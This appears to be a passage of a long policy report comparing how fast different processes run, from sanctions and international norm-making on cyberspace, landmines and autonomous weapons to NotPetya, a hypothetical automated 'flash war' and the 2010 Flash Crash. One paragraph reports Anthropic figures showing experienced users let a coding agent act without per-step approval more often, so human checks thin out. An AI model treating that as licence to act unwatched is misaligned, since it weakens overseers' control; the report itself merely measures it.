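The same data can give a success rate of 27% or 56%, depending on how unfinished and unknown cases are handled. Counting them as failures gives 27%, which is too harsh. Assuming they will turn out like the rest gives 56%, but long-running cases such as the US embargo on Cuba are probably less likely to succeed.

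Success ratings in the Global Sanctions Data Base rest largely on official statements and news reports. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, warn that such ratings are highly subjective and may be biased, because governments can hide their real aims. A government that no longer wants its sanctions also has a reason to call them a success when it lifts them.

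Sanctions also differ in their aims. In the same database, sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one, and Felbermayr and colleagues say that sanctions seldom stop a military operation once it has begun. But the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the 22nd package would make weapons production "harder, slower and more expensive" for Russia. Sanctions could do that without changing Russian policy, and much sooner than they could change it.

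### Do threats work better?

A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it faces a credible threat. Drezner (2003) infers in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successes should come before anyone imposes sanctions. The sanctions that are imposed would mostly target governments that have already decided to resist, which would make economic coercion look less effective than it is.

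The TIES data give this only partial support. Of the 576 successes under the broader definition, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after imposition, so threats account for 45% rather than most. Success rates are harder to compare:

- Of the 845 cases in which a government imposed sanctions, 37% succeeded.
- Of the 567 cases that never went beyond a threat, 46% succeeded. This flatters threats, because it leaves out those that failed and led to sanctions.
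- If all 1,412 cases had begun with a threat, only 19% of threats would have succeeded. This is too low, because some governments imposed sanctions without warning.

The true success rate for threats therefore lies between 19% and 46%, which could be above or below the rate for imposed sanctions. Successful threats are clearly cheaper and faster, since they need no legislation, enforcement or later negotiation over how to lift them. The count also excludes an unknown number of governments that never misbehaved because they expected sanctions.

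According to Felbermayr and colleagues, threats seem to work best when the demands are clear and precise, the expected costs to the target are high, and domestic groups can influence the target's policy. A sender that needs many governments' consent may struggle to make a precise threat because it doesn't yet know what they will all accept. Agreeing on the measures beforehand helps make the threat precise and speeds up adoption if the threat fails, as Western warnings to Russia did in February 2022.

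## Norm formation

Governments sometimes agree on a new standard of conduct in about a year, but they often take more than a decade. Sanctions depend partly on such standards, because a government that wants others to help punish an act has to persuade them that the act was wrong.

### Norms, treaties and habits

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) distinguishes norms from other rules by their "oughtness". People who share a norm think that states should follow it and disapprove of states that don't.

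A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. It may express a norm, but either can exist without the other. The nuclear powers have never joined a treaty banning all use of nuclear weapons, yet most governments would regard their use as deeply wrong. In 1928, Germany, Italy and Japan signed a treaty renouncing war, but it did not stop them from going to war.

A habit is something states regularly do without thinking that others ought to do it. Most navies paint their warships grey, but nobody would condemn a navy that chose another colour.

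A state's excuses for its behaviour are good evidence that a norm exists. In the 1990s the United States kept explaining why it needed landmines in Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that it would not have needed to explain this if it had not recognised a norm against them. A norm can therefore exist while some states break it. This makes norms harder to time than sanctions, because no signed document records when enough governments have come to share one.

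### Emergence, spread and internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and enters the second stage, cascade, in which it spreads quickly. Governments now adopt it even without pressure at home, because they want to belong, look legitimate or be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, states follow the norm almost automatically and stop debating it.

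Emergence takes up most of the measurable time. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and it took until 1930 for 20 countries to give women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The rate rose roughly tenfold, from one country every four years to more than two a year.

Internalisation has no clear end, since its main sign is that people no longer discuss the norm. It happens largely through training and repetition. After the first Geneva Convention of 1864 protected medical staff in war, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helped states teach the rule to their soldiers and publicised violations.

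The tipping point is less useful for prediction. Finnemore and Sikkink say that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them, but they acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why or when norms tip. Many norms never do. A powerful campaign against alcohol failed to tip, although it shared many organisers with the campaign for suffrage. Durations taken only from successful norms leave out such failures.

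### State conduct in cyberspace

In 1998 Russia proposed a UN resolution on information security, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote that December. The Assembly later appointed a series of expert groups, with members from 15 to 25 countries, which could issue a report only if every member agreed. The first group failed to agree on one in 2005. Later groups agreed on reports in 2010 and 2013, and the 2013 report accepted that international law applies in cyberspace.

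In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in another country, attack that country's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks.

The next group broke down in 2017, largely over how international law applies to cyberattacks. The Assembly then set up two rival processes, a small expert group backed by the United States and a Russian-backed group open to all UN members. Both reached agreement in 2021 and endorsed the eleven norms. In July 2025 the members agreed to create a permanent UN body to continue the work.

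It took almost 17 years to write the norms, nearly six more for all UN members to endorse them, and another four to agree on a permanent forum to discuss them.

Compliance has been much weaker than this agreement suggests. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on members to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, though a Russian expert had helped to write the norm on critical infrastructure. Russia denies such attacks, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that the norm has some force, but denying an attack carries little risk when attribution takes months or years.

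### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Most of the early dates below come from Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, and the rest from reports on the talks.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Campaigners set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control |
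| 2013 | A UN human rights expert calls for a moratorium, and CCW members agree to discuss the subject |
| 2014 | Informal expert talks begin in Geneva |
| 2017 | A formal group of government experts starts work |
| 2021 | A CCW review conference stops short of treaty negotiations |
| 2023 | Members ask the group to agree on elements of a future text |
| 4 September 2026 | The group agrees on those elements |
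| 21 November 2026 | Members agree to start drafting rules |

The usual figure of 13 years covers the period from the 2013 decision to the agreement of November 2026. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the 2013 decision. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether these should be binding. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* notes that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026.

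Even a binding text would take time to take effect. The CCW's most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, entered into force three years after states adopted it in 2003. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would first bind states at the end of 2031, 18 years after the subject reached the agenda.

The experts met formally for only ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, according to a transcript of a September 2026 meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Much of the other work took place in informal consultations. The resulting elements describe the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement and control, and cover risk reduction and accountability.

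Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Requiring consensus makes late objections powerful, because the other delegations must give way or risk losing three years of work.

These talks also fit the one-third rule poorly. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half the world's total, that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, yet no cascade followed. Being open to negotiation is a much weaker commitment than adopting a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that some states matter more than others, especially those a norm needs to achieve its purpose. The United States and Russia, two of the most important states for this norm, opposed a mandate for a treaty.

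### The landmine ban

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines also grew out of the CCW, but its supporters left that forum. In May 1996 a CCW conference ended without a ban, although more than 40 states wanted one. Canada invited these states to Ottawa that October, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking all governments to return within 14 months to sign a treaty.

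In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) describe what happened next. They took part in the negotiations on behalf of the ICRC, which strongly supported the ban.

- Austria circulated a draft within weeks and revised it after 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997.
- In June, 97 of the 156 states at a conference in Brussels signed a declaration supporting a total ban.
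- Negotiators met in Oslo on 1 September and adopted the final text on 18 September.
- In early December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for the norm against land mines in May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban. Twice as many signed the treaty seven months later, but only 11 had ratified it by the end of April 1998. It took effect in March 1999.

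The 14-month figure also leaves out most of the first stage. Campaigners formed an international coalition in 1992, and the treaty followed about five years later. That is still far less time than has been spent on cyberspace or autonomous weapons.

### Two quick agreements on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It asks states to review the legality of AI weapons, train the people who use them and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Nine months later, in November, the first group of states endorsed a revised version, and more than 50 had done so by the end of 2024. The declaration is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

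The February text had also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. The United States obtained a similar commitment from China separately. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and on 16 November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

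That statement took a year. Like many of the hotlines and incident agreements between rivals, it needed only two governments to agree. It does not define control or provide a way to verify it. Both presidents probably gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the decision. Two states cannot create a global norm alone, but Britain and France had already made similar commitments, so the statement extended a norm that was beginning to emerge among the nuclear powers.

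### Why the times differ

| Process | Clock runs from | Clock runs to | Time | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber norms | Russia's resolution, 1998 | Eleven norms, 2015 | Almost 17 years | Any country in the expert group |
| Autonomous weapons | CCW decision, 2013 | Agreement to draft, 2026 | 13 years | Any of 128 states |
| Landmine ban | Axworthy's call, 1996 | Signing, 1997 | 14 months | More than a third of the participants |
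| US–Chinese statement | Summit, 2023 | Summit, 2024 | 12 months | Either president |
| Political Declaration | US draft, February 2023 | First endorsements, November 2023 | 9 months | No other state |

Consensus explains much of the difference. If each of 128 states has a 99% chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is only about 28%, by the same calculation as for EU sanctions. The rules at Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and only states that had signed the Brussels declaration could vote. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea, the other states could refuse and carry on, whereas under consensus the United States could have blocked the treaty until it got one.

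Time spent in meetings explains much less. The five main landmine conferences lasted about 26 days in total, not counting weekends at Oslo. The autonomous weapons group met for 30 days from 2024 to 2026 and agreed only on elements of a text. The landmine negotiators mostly shared a goal before they met, whereas some states in the CCW doubt that new rules are needed. Russia told the September meeting that existing law is sufficient and that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Keeping the talks in the CCW also lets Russia block a treaty.

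The number of states matters less when an agreement requires little of them. All UN members accepted the voluntary cyber norms in 2021, but 20 experts had taken about a year to write them, and a similar group had failed ten years before that.

Supporters of the landmine ban also refused to delay the treaty over verification. Some governments wanted detailed inspections, as in disarmament treaties, and Germany hosted a meeting on the question. The ICRC replied that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons even without inspections. The final treaty relies mainly on members' own reports and allows fact-finding missions if other members have doubts.

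That solution would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A buried mine is physical evidence, but a supervised weapon may differ from an autonomous one only in a software setting. An inspector looking at a Patriot launcher in peacetime could not tell whether its crew would use the automatic mode in a war. Governments that expect rivals to cheat therefore have a reason to reject strict limits.

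Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. Chesterman also notes that states sometimes act quickly without such a disaster, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Princess Diana, who had campaigned against landmines, died the day before the Oslo conference on a landmine ban opened. Maslen and Herby credit the resulting media attention with helping the talks succeed. The attention probably strengthened existing support, since 97 states had already backed a ban in June.

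Autonomous weapons have not yet caused a comparable shock. The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab drew attention to AI in targeting, but people had approved the strike, so it did not clearly show the danger the Geneva talks are meant to address.

### Norms made by practice

The political scientist Ingvild Bode argues that militaries can create norms long before diplomats discuss them. She studied air defences with automated functions, such as Phalanx and Patriot. Over several decades, engineers, officers and crews settled how these systems would work, and it became normal for an operator to have a narrow role and a few seconds to decide. Governments came to accept this level of human control, although no international meeting had decided it was enough. That acceptance affects what they now consider reasonable for newer weapons.

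The dates support this argument. Phalanx went into production 36 years before the first Geneva talks, and the Pentagon wrote this existing practice into policy in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine may be having a similar effect. Chesterman, citing Bode among others, says that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that such weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

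The main objection is that state practice does not show what limits states must observe. Guns that automatically shoot down missiles could be a precedent for drones that automatically attack people, or an example of the narrow use that states should allow. Practice alone does not settle which interpretation is right. Silence is also hard to interpret. Governments that do not object to Ukraine's weapons may approve of them, may be making an exception for a friendly state, or may not know exactly how they work.

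International lawyers recognize an unwritten rule of customary law only when there is a general practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. Restraint can meet a similar test. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and leaders have often explained this in moral terms, which gives others grounds to condemn any future use. Bode's point still matters because negotiators start from what armies already do. But someone has to state a limit before governments can hold one another to it, and the November 2026 mandate is an attempt to write one down.

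### Is slowness a defect?

The longer talks on autonomous weapons last, the more time there is for military practice to set the standard, and support for limits may also fall. Chesterman observes that governments more able to use these weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even voluntary commitments. If that pattern holds, support will shrink and the talks will get harder as more armies buy the weapons.

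One argument for the slow route is that it can include states missing from the fast one. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but all three supported the elements agreed in September 2026. Rules that include the states with the most advanced weapons could do more to change how armies fight, even if they are less strict.

Recent events seem to strengthen this case. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest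 total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production of mines.

But slower talks probably would not have prevented any of this. The five countries all border Russia, which had refused to join and then invaded Ukraine. The realistic alternative in 1997 was probably no ban at all, since talks under the CCW had just failed to produce one. The political scientist Margarita Petrova goes further and argues that great-power opposition helped the bans on landmines and cluster munitions to spread.

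The cyber norms are a stronger counterexample. They took almost 17 years to write, with Russia involved throughout, and hackers linked to Russia violated one within months. Norms seem more likely to hold when others can see violations, when following them does not look too dangerous in a war, and when soldiers and officials learn them as part of their job. A long negotiation may help create these conditions, but not if the years are spent waiting for one government to drop an objection.

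A norm can also take hold before states are legally bound by it. The ICRC reminded the landmine negotiators that some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on using poison gas, yet the vast majority had observed it. Human rights law developed in a similar order, with the UN adopting a non-binding declaration in 1948 and the two main treaties based on it taking effect in 1976.

If some states still refuse a binding text on autonomous weapons in 2028, the best argument for accepting a voluntary one is that the United States, which prefers voluntary rules, might endorse it, and armies could start training soldiers to follow it at once. The risk is that governments would treat it as the end of the process. Its supporters could guard against that by setting a date for the next decision, and they could still negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines.

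## What sets the length of a cycle, and the processes compared

A software agent takes a step in about 2.6 seconds, while UN experts took almost 17 years to agree on norms for cyberspace, about 200 million times as long. The table compares the main processes. The times are measured from different starting events, which the left column gives.

| Process | Typical duration | Fastest known case | Tempo class | Slowest step | Who must agree |
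|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent, from instruction to result | 2.6 seconds a step plus tool time, minutes to hours a task | Under 1.7 seconds for a step | Machine-speed | Long-running tools | Nobody, unless the designer adds a pause |
| Ship's gun, from detecting a missile to the last chance to stop it | About 17 seconds | Under 6 seconds, for a missile at 900 metres a second | Machine-speed | Tracking and firing | Nobody, once the crew has switched on automatic mode |
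| Blocking a network flood, from its start | 3 seconds | At once, for some floods | Machine-speed | Recognising the pattern | Nobody |
| Isolating a computer, from the first alert | About 2 minutes | 128 seconds | Machine-speed | Comparing alerts | Nobody |
| Nuclear launch under attack, from the enemy launch | 27 minutes | Never carried out | Operational | The president's deliberation | The president |
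| Air strike, from aims to damage assessment | 3 days | Minutes, for a mobile target | Operational | Planning | The commander |
| Incident response, from break-in to recovery | Weeks to months | 20 minutes | Operational | Detection or recovery | Security chief and managers |
| Patching, from the fix's release | 43 days | 3 days, the strictest US federal deadline | Operational | Testing and scheduling | Staff who run the machines |
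| Public attribution, from the attack or its discovery | Weeks to years | 25 days | Deliberative | The decision to accuse | Ministers, often with allies |
| Intelligence estimate, from the request | 3 to 6 months | One evening | Deliberative | Drafting | Heads of the agencies, who may dissent |
| Adopting sanctions, from the event | Days to years | The same day | Deliberative | Overcoming objections | One president, 27 EU governments, or nine UN Council members with no veto |
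| International norm, from the first proposal | Often over a decade | 9 months | Deliberative | Agreeing on a text | Often every state in the talks |

The ranges overlap a good deal. An agent's task can outlast the US launch sequence, though nobody makes a decision during the task. The one-evening estimate of 1956 and the American sanctions of 2 August 1990 took less time than a planned air strike. The fastest norm took nine months, as long as the slowest estimate. The tempo classes are therefore a better guide to where people decide than to how long decisions take.

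Cycles also tend to take longer when more people must agree. Patching is the main exception, since it takes weeks even when a single department is in charge.

### Four limits

**Physics** governs the ship's gun and the nuclear launch decision. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair says the US launch procedure dates from the early 1960s, when planners had to allow for land-based missiles that could arrive in 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones that could arrive in 15. For a ship, the horizon matters as much as the missile's speed. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect a low-flying missile only within about

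distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. Doubling the radar's height adds only about 25 seconds. These are upper limits, since waves and the missile's small size may hide it for longer. AI cannot change a flight time or move the horizon, though it may help people notice preparations before a launch.

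**Computing** is the main limit on the speed of software agents and the automatic layers of network defence. At QNET, for example, Microsoft's software spent most of its two minutes comparing alerts. Faster models and chips shorten this work directly, so AI progress loosens this limit more than the others.

**Human attention** sets the pace of target review, much of incident response and the checking of an estimate. AI can ease this limit by sorting alerts and summarising documents, but it also produces more work for people to check, and they may respond by checking less of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks for approval of each action, let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. People who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Across Anthropic's wider business,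 people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still watching, which may be true, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

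**Consent** sets the pace of public attribution, most sanctions and norms. It also affects estimates and any incident response that would take an important service offline. AI can translate proposals, draft compromises and find wording each government has accepted before. But a government that objects to a ban on Russian oil may want an exemption, which better drafting does not provide. Changing the voting rule can save far more time, as it did for the landmine treaty, though the states that lose the vote may stay outside the agreement.

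Several processes have more than one limit on their speed. A planned strike is limited first by human attention, while staff choose the target, and then by physics, which sets the missile's minimum flight time.

### Amdahl's rule

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part takes *p* ÷ *s*. The whole job is then faster by a factor of

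speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

*Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time on one function. Even if that function took no time, the program would run only four times as fast.

Suppose an intelligence estimate takes 20 weeks, and writing the draft takes a fifth of that, or four weeks. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, then

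speedup = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.2

The estimate now takes 16.4 weeks. Even instant drafting would leave 16 weeks of other work, so a better writing model could save less than three more days.

The result depends heavily on *p*. Setting the questions and drafting took 11 of the 19 days spent on the 2002 Iraq estimate. If both stages had been ten times faster, the whole process would have been about 2.1 times faster. But those stages probably include a lot of waiting for colleagues, which a writing tool would not shorten. The saving from AI therefore depends on how much of the time goes on work that AI can do.

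The same rule limits the gain from adding agents. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested teams of one to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks. When the agents could do most of the subtasks independently, the teams were typically about 2.2 times faster than a single agent. When most subtasks depended on earlier ones, extra agents saved almost no time. Even on the most divisible work, the teams overall fell short of Amdahl's limit, though the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested. The formula leaves out the time agents spend coordinating, so a real team will often do worse than it predicts.

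*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the rule to people working with AI. In its model, agents take over the routine subtasks, but a person still has to think through whatever is new. Adding agents does not speed up that thinking. This follows from the model's assumptions, which the paper's simulations were not meant to prove. If AI learns to handle new problems well, the person's share will shrink. The paper also mentions using agents to do more routine work in the same time. Targeting software partly does this when it lets the same staff handle more targets a day.

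### Three minutes for the president

The nuclear launch decision is also limited by when evidence arrives. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the missiles at minute 1 and the warning teams report their first assessment at minute 4. If AI could make that assessment instantly, it would free at most three minutes, giving the president up to ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the ground radars would confirm the attack no sooner, so a president who wanted to wait for them before deciding would gain nothing.

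Amdahl's rule alone does not account for steps that have to wait for an outside event, since it assumes that each step can start as soon as the last one ends. Finishing the earlier steps faster does not make such a step start sooner.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers used a Ukrainian tax program to spread NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The responses took between a few hours and more than three years.

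| Date | Days after the attack | What happened | Tempo class |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Two years before | UN experts agree on a norm against damaging critical infrastructure | Deliberative |
| 27 June 2017 | 0 | NotPetya cripples the shipping company Maersk within minutes | Machine-speed |
| 27 June 2017 | 0 | Maersk's staff take about two hours to disconnect its global network | Operational |
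| 1 July 2017 | 4 | The US government publishes a technical alert | Operational |
| Early July 2017 | About 10 | Maersk finishes rebuilding its network | Operational |
| 15 February 2018 | 233 | Britain and the United States blame the Russian military | Deliberative |
| 15 March 2018 | 261 | The United States imposes sanctions | Deliberative |
| 30 July 2020 | 1,129 | The EU imposes sanctions | Deliberative |
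| 15 October 2020 | 1,206 | A US grand jury charges six Russian officers | Deliberative |

*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes computers at Maersk shutting down almost simultaneously, before IT staff could coordinate a defence. Disconnecting the network was too late to save most of them, but it could still prevent further spread. The company lost all but one of about 150 servers that controlled access to its systems. The last one, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken its office offline. The office's connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the drive to Britain via Nigeria. Rebuilding 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs then took ten days, and full recovery took nearly two months.

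A slow decision made earlier could have achieved more than any of this. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted a redesign of the network's security, but the company never carried it out, partly because executives' pay did not depend on it. Dividing the network into separate parts might have confined the damage to Ukraine. Patching alone would not have been enough, because NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched machines.

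Public warnings may have come in time to help other organisations. US-CERT's *Multiple Petya Ransomware Infections Reported* (2017), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, appeared on the day of the attack and pointed readers to the relevant Microsoft fix. By the next day the malware had disrupted a chocolate factory in Australia, according to Fortune's *Here's Who the Massive Ransomware Attack Hit Hardest* (2017). The fuller alert on day 4 was probably more useful for cleaning up and preparing for another attack than for stopping the first wave.

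The public accusation came long after most victims had recovered. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the American statement followed the British one within hours. Companies could still learn from the accusation that the attack had been an act of state policy, and it provided a basis for sanctions four weeks later.

Those sanctions could add only limited pressure. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* lists Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and six of its officers among the targets, but the Treasury had already sanctioned the agency and four of those officers in December 2016. The earlier sanctions had not prevented NotPetya six months later. For the other two officers, the new measures could make it harder to hold money abroad or deal with banks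 that fear American penalties.

The EU gained a legal basis for sanctions over cyberattacks only in May 2019, almost two years after NotPetya, and took another 14 months to use it. Even if AI had identified the attackers on the first day, the EU would still have had to wait for that law. *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, written by a lawyer at the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, explains that once such a law exists, governments must still agree on the evidence against each person or organisation, which is politically difficult.

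The EU finally listed six people and three organisations over several attacks, including NotPetya. The sanctions included travel bans, asset freezes and a ban on providing funds to those listed (EEAS, *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks*, 2020). CCDCOE doubts how much they would deter. Their more lasting benefit may be that the EU now has a law and a precedent, so it could respond faster to a later attack. The EU also avoided formally blaming the Russian state, which left more room for talks.

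The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* names four officers accused of developing parts of NotPetya. They are unlikely to face trial while they stay in Russia, but unlike sanctions on an agency, the criminal charges could lead to their arrest if they travel to a country that cooperates with the United States.

The UN norm on critical infrastructure, which came from the slowest of these processes, was already in place when Ukraine's banks and airport were attacked. It did not prevent the attack, but it let governments condemn such an attack without first negotiating a standard. They still took 233 days to name a culprit, which they had to do before they could accuse anyone of breaking the norm.

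## What happens when fast and slow processes meet

Governments were slow to respond to NotPetya, so it did not set off an immediate exchange of attacks. But if both sides in a crisis had automated systems that reacted to each other, the systems might attack each other several times before anyone with the power to stop them understood what was happening. Military writers call the extreme case a "flash war", after the "flash crash" that hit US share prices in 2010.

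### How a flash war could start

Suppose a patrol drone flies close to a rival navy's ship in a narrow strait, and the ship's software jams the drone's signals. The drone's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and directs other drones towards the ship. The ship's software then classifies the approaching group as a threat and opens fire. If each response takes two seconds, the two sides can respond seven times in the 15 seconds an officer needs to read a 60-word alert about the first response.

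Nothing has malfunctioned in this example, and nobody wanted a battle. Strategists call the result inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate actions provoke a stronger response than the people who took them expected. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, mentions the speed of autonomous weapons as one possible cause. Another is that defence planners might rely on AI recommendations that nobody can explain and that fail in unfamiliar situations.

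Speed alone would not produce a flash war. If each response is *r* times as strong as the one before, then

strength after *n* responses = starting strength × *r*ⁿ

Seven responses make the exchange 3.6 times as strong if *r* is 1.2, and reduce it to about a fifth of its original strength if *r* is 0.8. Faster systems get through the seven responses sooner, but the rules they follow determine whether the exchange grows or dies out. Neither navy could test beforehand which would happen, because each would keep its rules secret from the other.

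### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 2010 is a real case of automated systems in financial markets driving one another on. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The times below are New York time and come mainly from the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

| Time | What happened |
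|---|---|
| 14:32:00 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:32–14:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls 5.1% |
| 14:40–15:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 14:40 |
| 14:45:28 | Orders to buy have shrunk to under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini |
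| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 14:51 | The selling program stops |
| 15:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), this rule was flawed because the program's first sales raised the trading volume, which made it sell faster.

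Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds. Only 16 such accounts made up about 29% of the day's trading in the E-mini, but they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they could pass contracts on quickly but could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders made the crash worse by selling aggressively when few buyers were left, but did not cause it, though many people blamed them. The mutual fund company was not solely responsible either. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, long-term sellers as a group sold a net 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, and the company's program accounted for less than half of that selling.

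The five-second pause was a circuit breaker, a rule or device that automatically halts a fast process so that people can look at it. According to the final version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange's software stopped trading to prevent a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price outside a preset range. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the software carried out no trades. It then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does at the beginning of each trading day.

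CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the recovery. The timing fits, but CME had an interest in defending its own system, and low prices were also attracting buyers. An average adult can read about 20 words in five seconds, so few people could have used the pause to reconsider. The pause probably helped mainly by making every program wait and then matching the new orders together. It covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it ended.

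The crash and recovery took 36 minutes, but understanding the crash took months. Staff of the two US regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after 147, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### Where the comparison fails

The exchange could stop every trader at once because all trading in the E-mini went through its computers. No authority can stop two armed forces that way. The 2010 pause also applied equally to buyers and sellers, while a navy that paused alone might give its opponent an opening.

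Falling prices attract bargain hunters, whose buying helps push prices back up. Losses in battle have no such stabilizing effect, and may make a government more determined to retaliate. Exchanges could also cancel many of the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

Other differences make war less likely than trading to spiral suddenly. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini that day, and none could see who the others were, whereas two governments in a crisis usually know whom to call. Most weapons are also much slower than trading programs, and armies have to move people and supplies. The crash is good evidence that programs can produce an outcome nobody intended while each follows its own rule correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about how far a military exchange would go.

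### When corrections come late

Leaders who do intervene may be acting on old information. The simplest model of a late correction is

*dx/dt* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

Here *x* is the distance from a target, such as how far a force's alert level is above or below the level its leaders want. The leaders try to bring *x* back to zero, but the size of their correction depends on what *x* was τ hours ago. The constant *k* measures how strongly they correct.

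The process settles only if *k*τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, *x* oscillates steadily, and each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The correction is therefore strongest just as *x* passes through zero, which makes *x* overshoot.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 per hour, so leaders correct the reported gap at a rate of half its size each hour. With a one-hour delay, *k*τ is 0.5 and the process settles, but with a four-hour delay, *k*τ is 2 and the swings keep growing. The table assumes the gap was steady at 100 before corrections began.

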